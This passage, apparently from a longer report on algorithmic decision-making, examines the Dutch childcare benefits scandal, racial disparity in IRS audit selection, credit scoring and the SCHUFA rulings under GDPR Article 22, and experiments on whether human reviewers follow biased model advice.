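The Dutch state, through its tax authorities, pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents sometimes have to return money. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reconstructed how the tax authorities looked for fraud in the scheme, using a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority and the December 2020 findings of a parliamentary inquiry.

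In 2013 the tax authorities introduced a "risk classification model". Its developers had compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and the model could adjust itself as it processed new cases. It checked each application against several dozen risk factors and added up the points for those that applied to get a risk score. Applications with low scores went through automatically, and those with the highest scores went to an official.

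One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and applicants who were not got higher scores. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected that argument, and it does seem wrong, since asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen is asking about their nationality. Citizenship also did not determine who qualified for the benefit, because foreign parents who lived legally in the Netherlands and worked or studied could claim it.

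The official who received a high-scoring application had the power to label the parent a fraudster, but the system gave no reason for the score. The official knew only that something might be wrong and had to search the whole file for it. The family's payments were suspended as soon as the model selected their application, before the official began this search.

Officials then asked the parents for more evidence, but often would not tell them what was missing or what they had got wrong. If the childcare contract lacked a signature, or the parents had paid their own share of the costs late or only in part, the authorities could reclaim everything they had paid out and stop all future payments. For example, if a family had received €12,000 and failed to pay €300 of its share, a proportionate rule would have cost it a few hundred euros, but under the Dutch practice it could owe the full €12,000.

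Poorer families owed more for the same mistake. The state covered up to 96% of childcare costs for parents on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. On a childcare bill of €12,000, a family on the 96% rate would have to repay €11,520, and one on the 33.3% rate about €4,000. The authorities also automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" for parents they had labelled as fraudsters if those parents had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000. Those parents could not repay in instalments.

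Many families fell into debt. Some lost their homes or jobs, and others became ill or divorced. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. The parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. It admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face investigation.

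Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. The government had begun to tighten enforcement in 2011, two years before the model existed. The authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusations were correct.

Officials carried out some of the worst discrimination without the model. They searched their databases by nationality, and after an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. They also picked out families with Caribbean roots by hand, and some officials called these families an "Antillean nest".

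The repayment rules probably caused most of the harm to each family, while the model helped determine which families faced them. If the authorities had chosen applications by lottery, parents would still have had to repay everything they had received over a missing signature. If repayments had been proportionate, a biased model would still have wrongly put more foreign parents through suspensions and checks, but far fewer of them would have lost their homes.

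### Race and tax audits in the United States

Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency doesn't ask taxpayers about their race and its selection software doesn't use race. They studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and roughly 780,000 audits.

They first used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black, then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method divides each taxpayer between the two groups, so that someone with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. If *b* is the probability and *Y* is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, the audit rate for Black taxpayers is the sum of *b* × *Y* divided by the sum of *b*. This method gives a rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and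 0.43% for others, a difference of 0.81 percentage points, but it understates the gap because it mixes the two groups.

The other method fits a straight line to audit rates against the estimated probability, from 0 to 1. It overstates the gap, at 1.34 points, because audit rates rise with that probability even among people of the same race. The researchers confirmed both errors by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where many people state their race. The true gap should therefore lie between the two figures.

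Most of the gap arises among people who claim the EITC. An earlier version of the study found that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of the audits, according to ABC News' *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underreporting don't explain the disparity.

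To find the cause, the researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits, which show what people actually owed. They ranked the EITC returns among them by different targets and selected the top 1.45%, the share that the IRS audits.

| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| IRS selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
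| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A simulated model that looks for wrongly claimed credits produces almost the same racial disparity in audits as the IRS, while one that looks for all unpaid tax reverses it. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, an error that the researchers found more often on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest sums of unpaid tax come mostly from people who hide business income, and Black taxpayers are underrepresented in this group. The close match is strong evidence that the IRS's disparity is caused by what its model looks for, but it isn't proof, because the IRS keeps that model confidential.

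The agency's choice has a practical reason. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $23, or $370 if the return includes substantial business income. Under the model for total unpaid tax, 93% of audits would be the $370 kind, compared with 3% under the model for credits. Each audit would also uncover about $4,200 more, easily covering the extra cost, but the IRS might not have enough trained examiners to do as many audits.

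Examiners can't correct this disparity by being fair to the people they audit. An examiner may judge correctly whether a child lived with the claimant, but the business owner who hid $50,000 was not selected for audit.

The IRS (2023) told Congress that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It cut the number of EITC audits and changed how it scores information about where children live. According to the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), the IRS also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from some categories of return and now looks for the most productive cases as the tax season goes on. One of the IRS's two machine-learning pilots tests the study's proposal to look for larger amounts of misreported business income.

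The IRS often lacked parents' Social Security numbers, particularly those of Black and Hispanic fathers, so it had trouble confirming that a child belonged to the person claiming the credit. TIGTA reports that the IRS has filled many of those gaps, though more numbers are still missing for these fathers than for white ones.

TIGTA criticised the IRS in May 2025 for setting no measurable goals for reducing the disparity in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. The IRS had done a preliminary analysis of its new scoring model but thought it too early to publish the results. Fewer EITC audits will narrow the overall gap, because most of it comes from those audits. But if the IRS halved them without changing how it selects claimants, Black claimants would still be about three times as likely as other claimants to be audited.

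### Is being selected a decision?

When an official examines a flagged return and signs the assessment, Article 22 of the GDPR normally doesn't apply to that assessment. But software alone chose which return to examine. If this choice counts as a decision that significantly affects the taxpayer, the authority needs a specific law that permits it and protects the people concerned.

The Dutch government's lawyers raised this possibility in March 2024. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the MP Six Dijkstra concluded that automated risk profiles are illegal without such a law. The government asked the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whose answer in October 2024 partly supported both sides.

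It agreed that selection is a decision, because in its view any choice by a system that has consequences for a person counts as one. It also pointed out that software that marks 1% of claims as risky also profiles the other 99%, but gives them a different profile.

But the regulator did not think an ordinary check affects anyone significantly. Answering questions and waiting longer for an assessment are normal parts of paying tax, and people can't complain that a check makes it more likely their mistakes will be found. Selection becomes significant if it automatically leads to something more serious, such as an unannounced home visit, or if it has lasting effects. The same tax return rules might select the same person year after year, or the tax office might pass the flag to other authorities. A group might also face a structurally and substantially higher chance of investigation.

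The regulator would therefore allow automated risk selection without a special law if the authority meets five conditions:

- it has looked for possible discrimination in advance and dealt with it;
- it checks regularly for discrimination that it missed;
- the selection has no consequences until an official has reviewed the case in a meaningful way;
- the flag doesn't automatically cause other significant effects, for example through storage or sharing;
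- the person can find out about the selection.

The review is meaningful only if the official knows how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. The Dutch childcare system would have failed this test because officials did not know why an application had scored high. It would have failed even with better-informed officials, because payments were suspended before any review.

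The regulator's view puts too much confidence in the checks. A higher chance of discovery does no injustice to someone who has made a mistake, but in the example of the 100,000 claims, an honest person has a 10% chance of a wrongful penalty if flagged and none otherwise. Even a check that reaches the right result can cause hardship by delaying a refund. About two-thirds of EITC audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, and in 2014 the credit alone could be worth up to $6,143 to a parent with three children. A delay of several months can be harder on that parent than on a taxpayer with savings.

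The exception for groups that face a much higher risk could cover some of these cases. But the regulator set no threshold, so it is unclear whether the exception would apply to the minority in the example, whose members have six times the risk, though still only 0.33%.

The courts have not settled the matter either. The Dutch court in the SyRI case found that a risk report significantly affects the person concerned, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection regulator, cites that ruling when discussing flags that have lasting effects. The Court of Justice's credit-score ruling showed that a preparatory step can itself be a decision. In a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government denied that the regulator's reading was less strict than the court's. In answers to MPs published by the Tweede Kamer that year, it acknowledged that the standards for automated risk selection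 were still developing.

The regulator had not investigated whether the tax office met its five conditions. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (August 2025), it urged the tax office to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against those conditions and asked for the plan by December 1.

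## Lending: the credit score and the cut-off

A credit score has a more exact meaning than a recruiter's match score or a tax authority's risk flag. It represents an estimate of how likely someone is to repay, which the lender can later compare with how many of its borrowers did repay. Many lenders decide most applications using the score and a few fixed rules, and send only the close cases to a loan officer.

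### How a scorecard works

To build a scorecard, a bank takes loans it made a few years ago and separates the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. Suppose 30,000 borrowers repaid and 1,000 defaulted. The odds of repayment are then 30 to 1, which is the same as a default risk of 1 in 31, or 3.2%.

The bank next looks for characteristics that distinguish borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. Of the 3,200 borrowers who had missed a payment to another company in the year before they applied, 3,000 repaid and 200 defaulted, so their odds of repaying were 15 to 1. The other 27,800 had odds of almost 34 to 1, about 2.25 times as good.

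Income, existing debts and time in the current job also matter, but they overlap, because people who miss payments often have large debts too. The bank therefore fits all the characteristics together, usually with logistic regression. This statistical method treats the natural logarithm of the odds, written ln(odds), as a sum with one term for each characteristic. The bank then rescales the sum into points:

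score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

factor = points to double the odds ÷ ln 2

The bank can choose any scale. If it wants 20 extra points to mean the odds double, the factor is 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.85. If it wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1, the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 502. A year without missed payments then adds 28.85 × ln 2.25, or about 23 points, assuming it doesn't overlap with anything else on the scorecard.

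An applicant with odds of 20 to 1 of repaying scores 502 + 28.85 × ln 20, or about 588. Her risk of default is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, compared with 3.2% for someone who scores 600. The bank's cut-off is 600, so it declines her application.

### Twenty good borrowers and one bad one

The cut-off comes from the bank's finances. If the bank earns €300 on a repaid loan and loses €9,000 on a default, it breaks even at odds of 30 to 1. If it lent to 21 people who scored 588, it would on average earn €6,000 from the 20 who repaid and lose €9,000 on the one who didn't.

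Refusing all 21 is therefore sensible for the bank, even though 20 of them would have repaid. The score can't identify those 20, and because the bank refuses them, it never finds out who they were. This is the selective labels problem again, as with tax returns that nobody audits. Lenders can reduce it by making a few experimental loans below the cut-off, or by checking how the people they refused later paid other companies.

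A bank that earned €450 on each good loan would break even at 20 to 1 and could accept her.

A single mistake in her file could also account for the 12 points she lacks. If another company had wrongly reported a missed payment, correcting the record would add about 23 points and raise her score to 611. A loan officer who asked about the missed payment might discover the error, but no officer would ask at a bank that automatically declines everyone below 600.

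### What the loan officer can still change

Many lenders have a referral band, a range of scores on either side of the cut-off where a loan officer makes the decision. Suppose the bank introduces one from 580 to 619 and receives 1,000 applications.

| Score | Odds of repayment | Default risk | Applications | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 or more | 60 to 1 or better | 1.6% or less | 650 | Automatic approval |
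| 600 to 619 | 30 to 1 up to about 58 to 1 | 3.2% down to 1.7% | 70 | Officer decides, software recommends approval |
| 580 to 599 | 15 to 1 up to about 29 to 1 | 6.3% down to 3.3% | 80 | Officer decides, software recommends refusal |
| Below 580 | Worse than 15 to 1 | More than 6.3% | 200 | Automatic refusal |

An officer now reviews the application of the woman who scored 588, and can ask for payslips, correct a wrong entry and run the score again. The officer can also consider things the scorecard has no field for, such as a permanent contract that starts next month, or offer her a smaller loan. But most of the people the bank refuses still never reach an officer.

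The officers' freedom within the band is also limited, because lenders commonly monitor overrides and may cap them. If this bank lets its officers approve at most 10% of the 80 applicants who score between 580 and 599, they can approve eight. With average repayment odds of about 21 to 1, roughly 76 of the 80 would repay. Even if all eight approved applicants repaid, the officers would have had to turn away about 68 others who would also have repaid.

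A bank has good reasons to cap its officers' discretion. At 588 points it loses about €143 on an average loan, so an officer who approves applicants at random, or because they look honest, costs it money. Officers can improve on the score only by finding applicants whose real odds of repaying are better than 30 to 1. Discretion also lets officers favour applicants who remind them of themselves. Researchers have run experiments to see how well lenders use such discretion.

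Paperwork, like the cap, can push officers towards following the score. To approve someone below the cut-off, an officer may have to write down a reason, attach evidence and ask a manager to countersign. To refuse the same person, the officer only has to confirm the recommendation. American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons, but the software can supply those from the scorecard. If the approval takes half an hour and the refusal takes two minutes, an officer with 20 files left on a Friday afternoon has a reason to follow the score even without automation bias.

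A bank could require officers to give a written reason whether they approve or refuse a loan. This would use up some of the time the scorecard saves, but officers would at least have to look at the file before refusing, and the bank could later check whether their reasons did more than repeat the score.

### The loan that OQ didn't get

In many countries banks also buy scores from credit agencies, which combine data from many lenders and other companies. SCHUFA, a private company, is the largest in Germany and has data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as others in the group have.

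The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned a woman, called OQ in the court papers, whom a lender refused a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's article for Verfassungsblog, and described its method in broad terms. If that figure is a probability of repayment, her odds of repaying were about 6 to 1, which would give her 554 points on the invented scorecard.

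SCHUFA refused to say which factors went into the score or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. SCHUFA argued that there was nothing left to decide because it had given OQ enough information and had already deleted the score, but the Court of Justice still answered the question.

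The Court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Court treated the score as based solely on automated processing.

The Wiesbaden court found that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. The Court of Justice concluded that a score with such a determining role significantly affects the person. Calculating it is therefore an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

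This moved the legal decision from the bank back to the agency. Whether a bank employee had signed the refusal letter no longer mattered, because the agency had made its own automated decision before the employee opened the file.

The Court's main reason was that OQ would otherwise have had a right to information but no way to get it from either company. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have to explain its own decision, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

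The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not the person objects. A score that lenders draw on strongly is therefore illegal unless one of the exceptions covers it. The obvious candidate for an exception was a German law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the law was enough, because it regulated only the use of a score and not its calculation. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it was.

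### One score, several banks

The judgment makes the legal status of a score depend on how someone else later uses it. Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision if one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not if another weighs it with other evidence. Yet the agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it can't know how every future customer will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may use credit scores too. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision.

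This would be simpler, but it would also cover scores that hardly influence anyone. A phone shop might buy a score and still give a contract to nearly everyone who asks. Calling that score a significant decision about the customer would be a very loose reading of Article 22.

The Court also said little about the cut-off. An applicant with 588 points fails at one bank and passes at another, so the score alone can't explain a refusal. The agency can tell her why she has 588 points, but only the bank can tell her that she needed 600. Making the agency responsible closes the gap that the Court identified, but to understand a refusal she still needs answers from both companies.

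A more practical difficulty is that the Court didn't investigate how German banks use scores. It interprets EU law and normally takes the facts from the national court that referred the question. The finding that low scores led to refusal "in almost all cases" came from the Wiesbaden court and didn't bind judges elsewhere in cases about other borrowers and banks. Each new claimant therefore faced the question of who must show how strongly the bank relied on the score. A refused customer usually has only a short letter, while the evidence is in the bank's files.

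### Who has to show what the bank did

German courts gave opposite answers. LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, ruled for the claimant in its *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025). It presumed that a company that pays for SCHUFA's services relies on its scores, unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. Paying for a score doesn't show that it settled a particular application, though companies presumably don't buy scores to ignore them. The bank in the invented example also pays for the scores of people who score 610, and its officers can refuse them for other reasons.

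Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) took the stricter view less than three months later. Under its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), a claimant who wants to stop automated scoring must show specifically that a company's decision in their own case rested entirely or mainly on the score. Article 22 doesn't protect people from the mere calculation of a probability. Another appeal ruling from 2025, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), added that a possible or abstract risk of the score influencing a decision is not enough.

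This fits the wording of the "draws strongly" test, but it requires the borrower to produce evidence that only the bank has. A right that depends on seeing the bank's internal records is of little use to a borrower who has received only a two-line refusal.

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), settled much of this on October 21, 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. The lawyer Clemens Pfitzer describes one of them in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026). A man received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023 listing the scores it had sent to companies over the previous year. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, a difference of about 75 points on the invented scorecard.

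The two scores may have differed for a good reason. The Bayreuth judgment describes how SCHUFA adjusts a person's basic score for the customer's industry and the type of contract, so two products from one bank could lead to two scores. But the letter to the man gave no explanation, and he sued to find out how SCHUFA had calculated the scores.

The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell a man the weight of the criteria that most influenced his credit score, without deciding whether the score had harmed him. The BGH overturned this. It agreed that calculating the score is a decision, even before SCHUFA sends it to anyone. But it held that the right to an explanation under the GDPR arises only if another company relied substantially on the score when deciding about a contract. SCHUFA says it calculates one of his scores, the basic score of 20.22%, only for his information. If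 the Dresden court confirms this, he has no right under the GDPR to an explanation of that score.

SCHUFA won the appeal, but the judgment made it easier for refused borrowers to prove that a company relied on their score. They still bear the burden of proof in principle, but according to Pfitzer, they now need to show only that SCHUFA sent the company a score and that an unfavourable decision about a contract followed soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was the main cause unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The BGH expressly departed from the stricter approach of six higher regional courts, including Munich's. It reasoned that rights under EU law must work in practice, and that here none of the three parties has all the information.

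When a refusal follows a credit score, the court assumes that the score caused the refusal. Beata Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (netzpolitik.org, 2026).

The presumption is only a rough guess about any single refusal, and it will sometimes be wrong. A bank may refuse someone with a poor score because he lost his job the week before. SCHUFA doesn't have the bank's file either, so it will need the bank's help to show this. But it has a contract with the bank and can ask for that help in advance, whereas a refused customer has no such leverage. It therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on SCHUFA.

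The four cases have gone back to Dresden, and the claimants may rewrite the requests that the BGH found too vague. It is still undecided how much SCHUFA must tell them (Nicolas, 2026, *SCHUFA-Urteil*), but the BGH followed the Court of Justice's 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling and required an intelligible explanation rather than a formula.

### "We make our own assessment"

Hubrig describes how banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it supplied only a non-binding probability and that the bank had decided. Since the 2023 judgment, a bank that blames the score helps to prove that the agency made an automated decision. If the bank emphasises its own assessment instead, it helps to keep the score outside Article 22.

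German banking law requires banks to assess a borrower's creditworthiness themselves, so they can argue that the score is one factor among several. The BGH rejected this argument as an answer to the presumption. A duty to make an independent assessment doesn't show how much weight the score has in practice.

The court was right to separate the two, because a low score can be decisive even where a high one doesn't guarantee a loan. The bank with the referral band is like the employer whose recruiters read only the top 50 files. It can truthfully say that its officers weigh other factors, but they do so only for the 150 people in the band and not for the 200 who scored below 580.

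A bank could rebut the presumption better with figures than with a description of its policy. Having lent to 60 of the last 200 applicants with scores like the claimant's would be good evidence that a low score doesn't automatically lead to refusal, but if the bank had lent to only two of them, it would be hard to believe that the score was just one factor.

The presumption could also lead banks to produce more paperwork. An officer who adds "income also considered" to every refusal makes the file look better without changing any applicant's result. Courts will have to distinguish such notes from a real assessment.

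### Germany's scoring law

The 2023 SCHUFA judgment left German credit scoring without a secure legal basis. Parliament then added § 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, effective November 20, 2026. *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026), a statement from iff, a Hamburg institute that studies consumer finance, describes the section as a direct reaction to the ruling. Parliament included it in an act that implements an EU directive on consumer credit, although the directive didn't require it.

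Section 37a permits scoring that Article 22 would otherwise prohibit, but it limits the data that can go into a score. The final text and the reasons for it appear in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report. Nobody may calculate such a score from:

- a person's age, sex or name;
- data from social networks;
- payments into and out of bank accounts;
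- addresses;
- especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

The rules on unpaid bills carry over from the old law. An agency can count an ordinary unpaid bill if the creditor has sent two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and has warned the debtor that an agency might take the debt into account. The debtor can stop this by disputing the bill. Separate rules apply to debts that a court has confirmed or the debtor has acknowledged.

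The ban on addresses is stricter than the old law, which let companies use an address as long as the score didn't depend on it alone. The committee thought this made the rule too easy to avoid. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to a ban without exceptions and said the draft failed to provide legal certainty. Addresses may well help predict defaults, but a score that uses them partly penalises people for what their neighbours did. The ban doesn't prevent companies from using addresses to detect fraud.

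None of these rules limits where a bank sets the cut-off. A bank can still refuse everyone below 600, or raise the cut-off to 620 next month, as long as the score contains only permitted data. The committee also states that § 37a lifts only the prohibition in Article 22, so the GDPR's general duties still apply.

The new law partly meets Hubrig's main objection to the BGH judgment. She argues that people should be able to examine a score before it does any damage, and that the BGH turned the GDPR's right to information into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Early access matters to anyone who wants to correct a mistake before applying for a mortgage. Under § 37a, a person can ask for the data and criteria behind a score, the weight of the most influential ones, the score's predictive value and the names of the companies that received it. The wording does not require a refusal first. The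 courts have yet to say how detailed the answers must be.

The committee suggests that an agency could express a score's predictive value as a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a scoring model separates people who default from people who don't. This is an odd choice for a law that demands clear and simple language. The coefficient describes the whole model, so a woman with 588 points couldn't use it to judge how far to trust her own score. The committee's other suggestion, to compare her score with those of other parts of the population, would probably help her more.

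SCHUFA had already introduced a new score on March 17, 2026. Nicolas reports that it uses twelve published criteria. A short list makes it easier for people to spot a wrong entry, the kind of mistake that could lose the applicant her 23 points. Hubrig doubts that the new score is as transparent as SCHUFA claims. The BGH cases don't resolve this because they concern letters about the old score.

Section 37a also gives people the right to contest a decision based on a score, state their view and have a person decide. The committee explains that this right applies to each company's own decisions. SCHUFA's employees can therefore correct a score, but only the bank's employees can approve the loan, and they can't change SCHUFA's record.

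The committee expects few people to use the right. It assumes that consumers make eight million requests for information a year, that 5% receive something other than a positive report, and that 5% of those people object. That gives 20,000 challenges a year. It allows 15 minutes for each one, including finding the data and writing a reply. At €34 an hour, each challenge costs the company €8.50.

Fifteen minutes is enough to find a payment recorded under the wrong name, but probably not to judge whether a self-employed applicant with an irregular income can afford a loan. The same act extends credit checks to loans under €200, including many "buy now, pay later" purchases. Even the €8.50 review could cost more than the lender earns on a loan for a €60 pair of shoes, so few lenders are likely to have an officer look at such an application unless the customer objects.

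## What reviewers do when they see a score

A loan officer who sees an applicant's score can err by following an inaccurate score or by overruling an accurate one. Researchers have mostly studied these mistakes separately. Some give people advice with a known fault and test whether they correct it. Others look at what happened after managers, lenders or tax inspectors overruled a model.

### Professionals with a fair and an unfair model

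In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an online experiment with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

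The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used each applicant's gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI advice, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. Those with a model saw an overall grade for each applicant and a plus or minus for each characteristic. The professionals earned more if the people they chose did more sums or repaid more, and most would have earned more by always following either model. The researchers also warned the people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

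The warning made no visible difference. The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The models still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Their own preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without a model.

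Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A reviewer who often disagrees with a model may introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 45% of them, regardless of whether they are right, will fix 9 of the 20 errors but reverse 36 of the 80 correct recommendations, leaving 47 wrong decisions instead of 20. To improve on this model, the reviewer would have to reject its wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate of its right ones.

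EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre group behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, although adding up numbers is not much like a real job and the choices didn't affect anyone's career.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people found through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They were ordinary participants, not recruiters.

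In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read a job description and the CVs of five men and to choose three for interview. Four of the men were about equally well qualified. Two of these four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The CVs indicated race or ethnicity through names and membership of student and heritage groups. The fifth man's CV was written for a different job, and the AI never recommended him.

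The first round had no AI advice. In the others, the researchers controlled how biased the recommendations were. For moderate bias, they measured how often three real language models favoured White candidates when ranking CVs, then matched that rate or reversed the preference. For severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The researchers left out any round in which a participant chose the unqualified man, so in every remaining round the participant had turned down exactly one of the four good candidates. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

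| AI advice | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Probability of choosing both White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Both White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Both of the other candidates only | 0% | 9% |

The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs such as housekeeper or usher. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes lead author Kyra Wilson as saying, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." That may be too generous to the participants, who went along with the AI 90% of the time even when it was fairly obviously biased, recommending both White candidates and nobody else.

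On the other hand, the participants were choosing between equally good candidates, so they lost nothing by using the advice to break a tie. The experiment doesn't show that they would have turned down a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. In about 15% of all rounds, participants chose the unqualified man against the AI's advice, so some may not have been reading carefully.

Ties matter in real hiring, though. A recruiter with 50 files may find 20 candidates who are hard to tell apart and have time to interview only eight. If the recruiter uses the score to settle all those close calls, any bias in the score carries over into the interview list.

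The different tasks probably explain much of the gap between the two experiments. The Italian and German professionals first stated which characteristics they preferred, then compared applicants who differed in age, income and education. They therefore had their own grounds for choosing, whereas the American participants had almost none.

Wilson and colleagues also tried a possible remedy. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. These participants made less stereotyped choices, a shift the researchers put at about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test seemed to affect which groups people chose for which jobs, rather than how closely they followed the AI.

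Distrusting the AI only partly protected people from its influence. Those who rated its advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates than when it gave no advice.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow a model only when it confirms what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, call this selective adherence when the belief is a stereotype. Unlike automation bias, it would lead a reviewer to accept wrong predictions mainly about some groups.

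Their experiments in the Netherlands separated these two effects. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It again made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

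Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and found neither effect. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but it would mean the result could fade as people forget the scandal. The officials were also judging an invented teacher, so they may have been more careful than they would be with the fortieth file of the day.

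In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts where crime will happen. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuitive judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

An officer who behaves like this might catch a strange recommendation. But when the model has the same bias as the officer, the officer's agreement will look like a second opinion even though it adds no new information. A fair model doesn't solve the problem, because the officer may reject its recommendations in exactly the cases where they would correct the officer's own bias.

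The American participants did nearly the opposite. Those who said the AI's advice was unimportant to them changed their choices by 4% on average when the AI favoured White men for well-paid jobs and other men for badly paid ones. When the AI reversed this pattern, they changed their choices by 49.3%. They may have recognised the familiar stereotype as discrimination but missed an equally strong bias in the other direction. This exploratory result relies on what people said afterwards, but it suggests that training reviewers to spot well-known stereotypes could leave them open to unfamiliar ones.

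Explanations don't reliably solve these problems. The professionals in Italy and Germany could see how gender and nationality affected each applicant's grade, and they followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Wilson and colleagues note that in earlier studies, explanations helped with some tasks but not others, often depending on their type. Neither experiment used the fluent written summaries that newer hiring products generate, which may be more persuasive than a row of plus and minus signs.

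### Managers who overrule a hiring test

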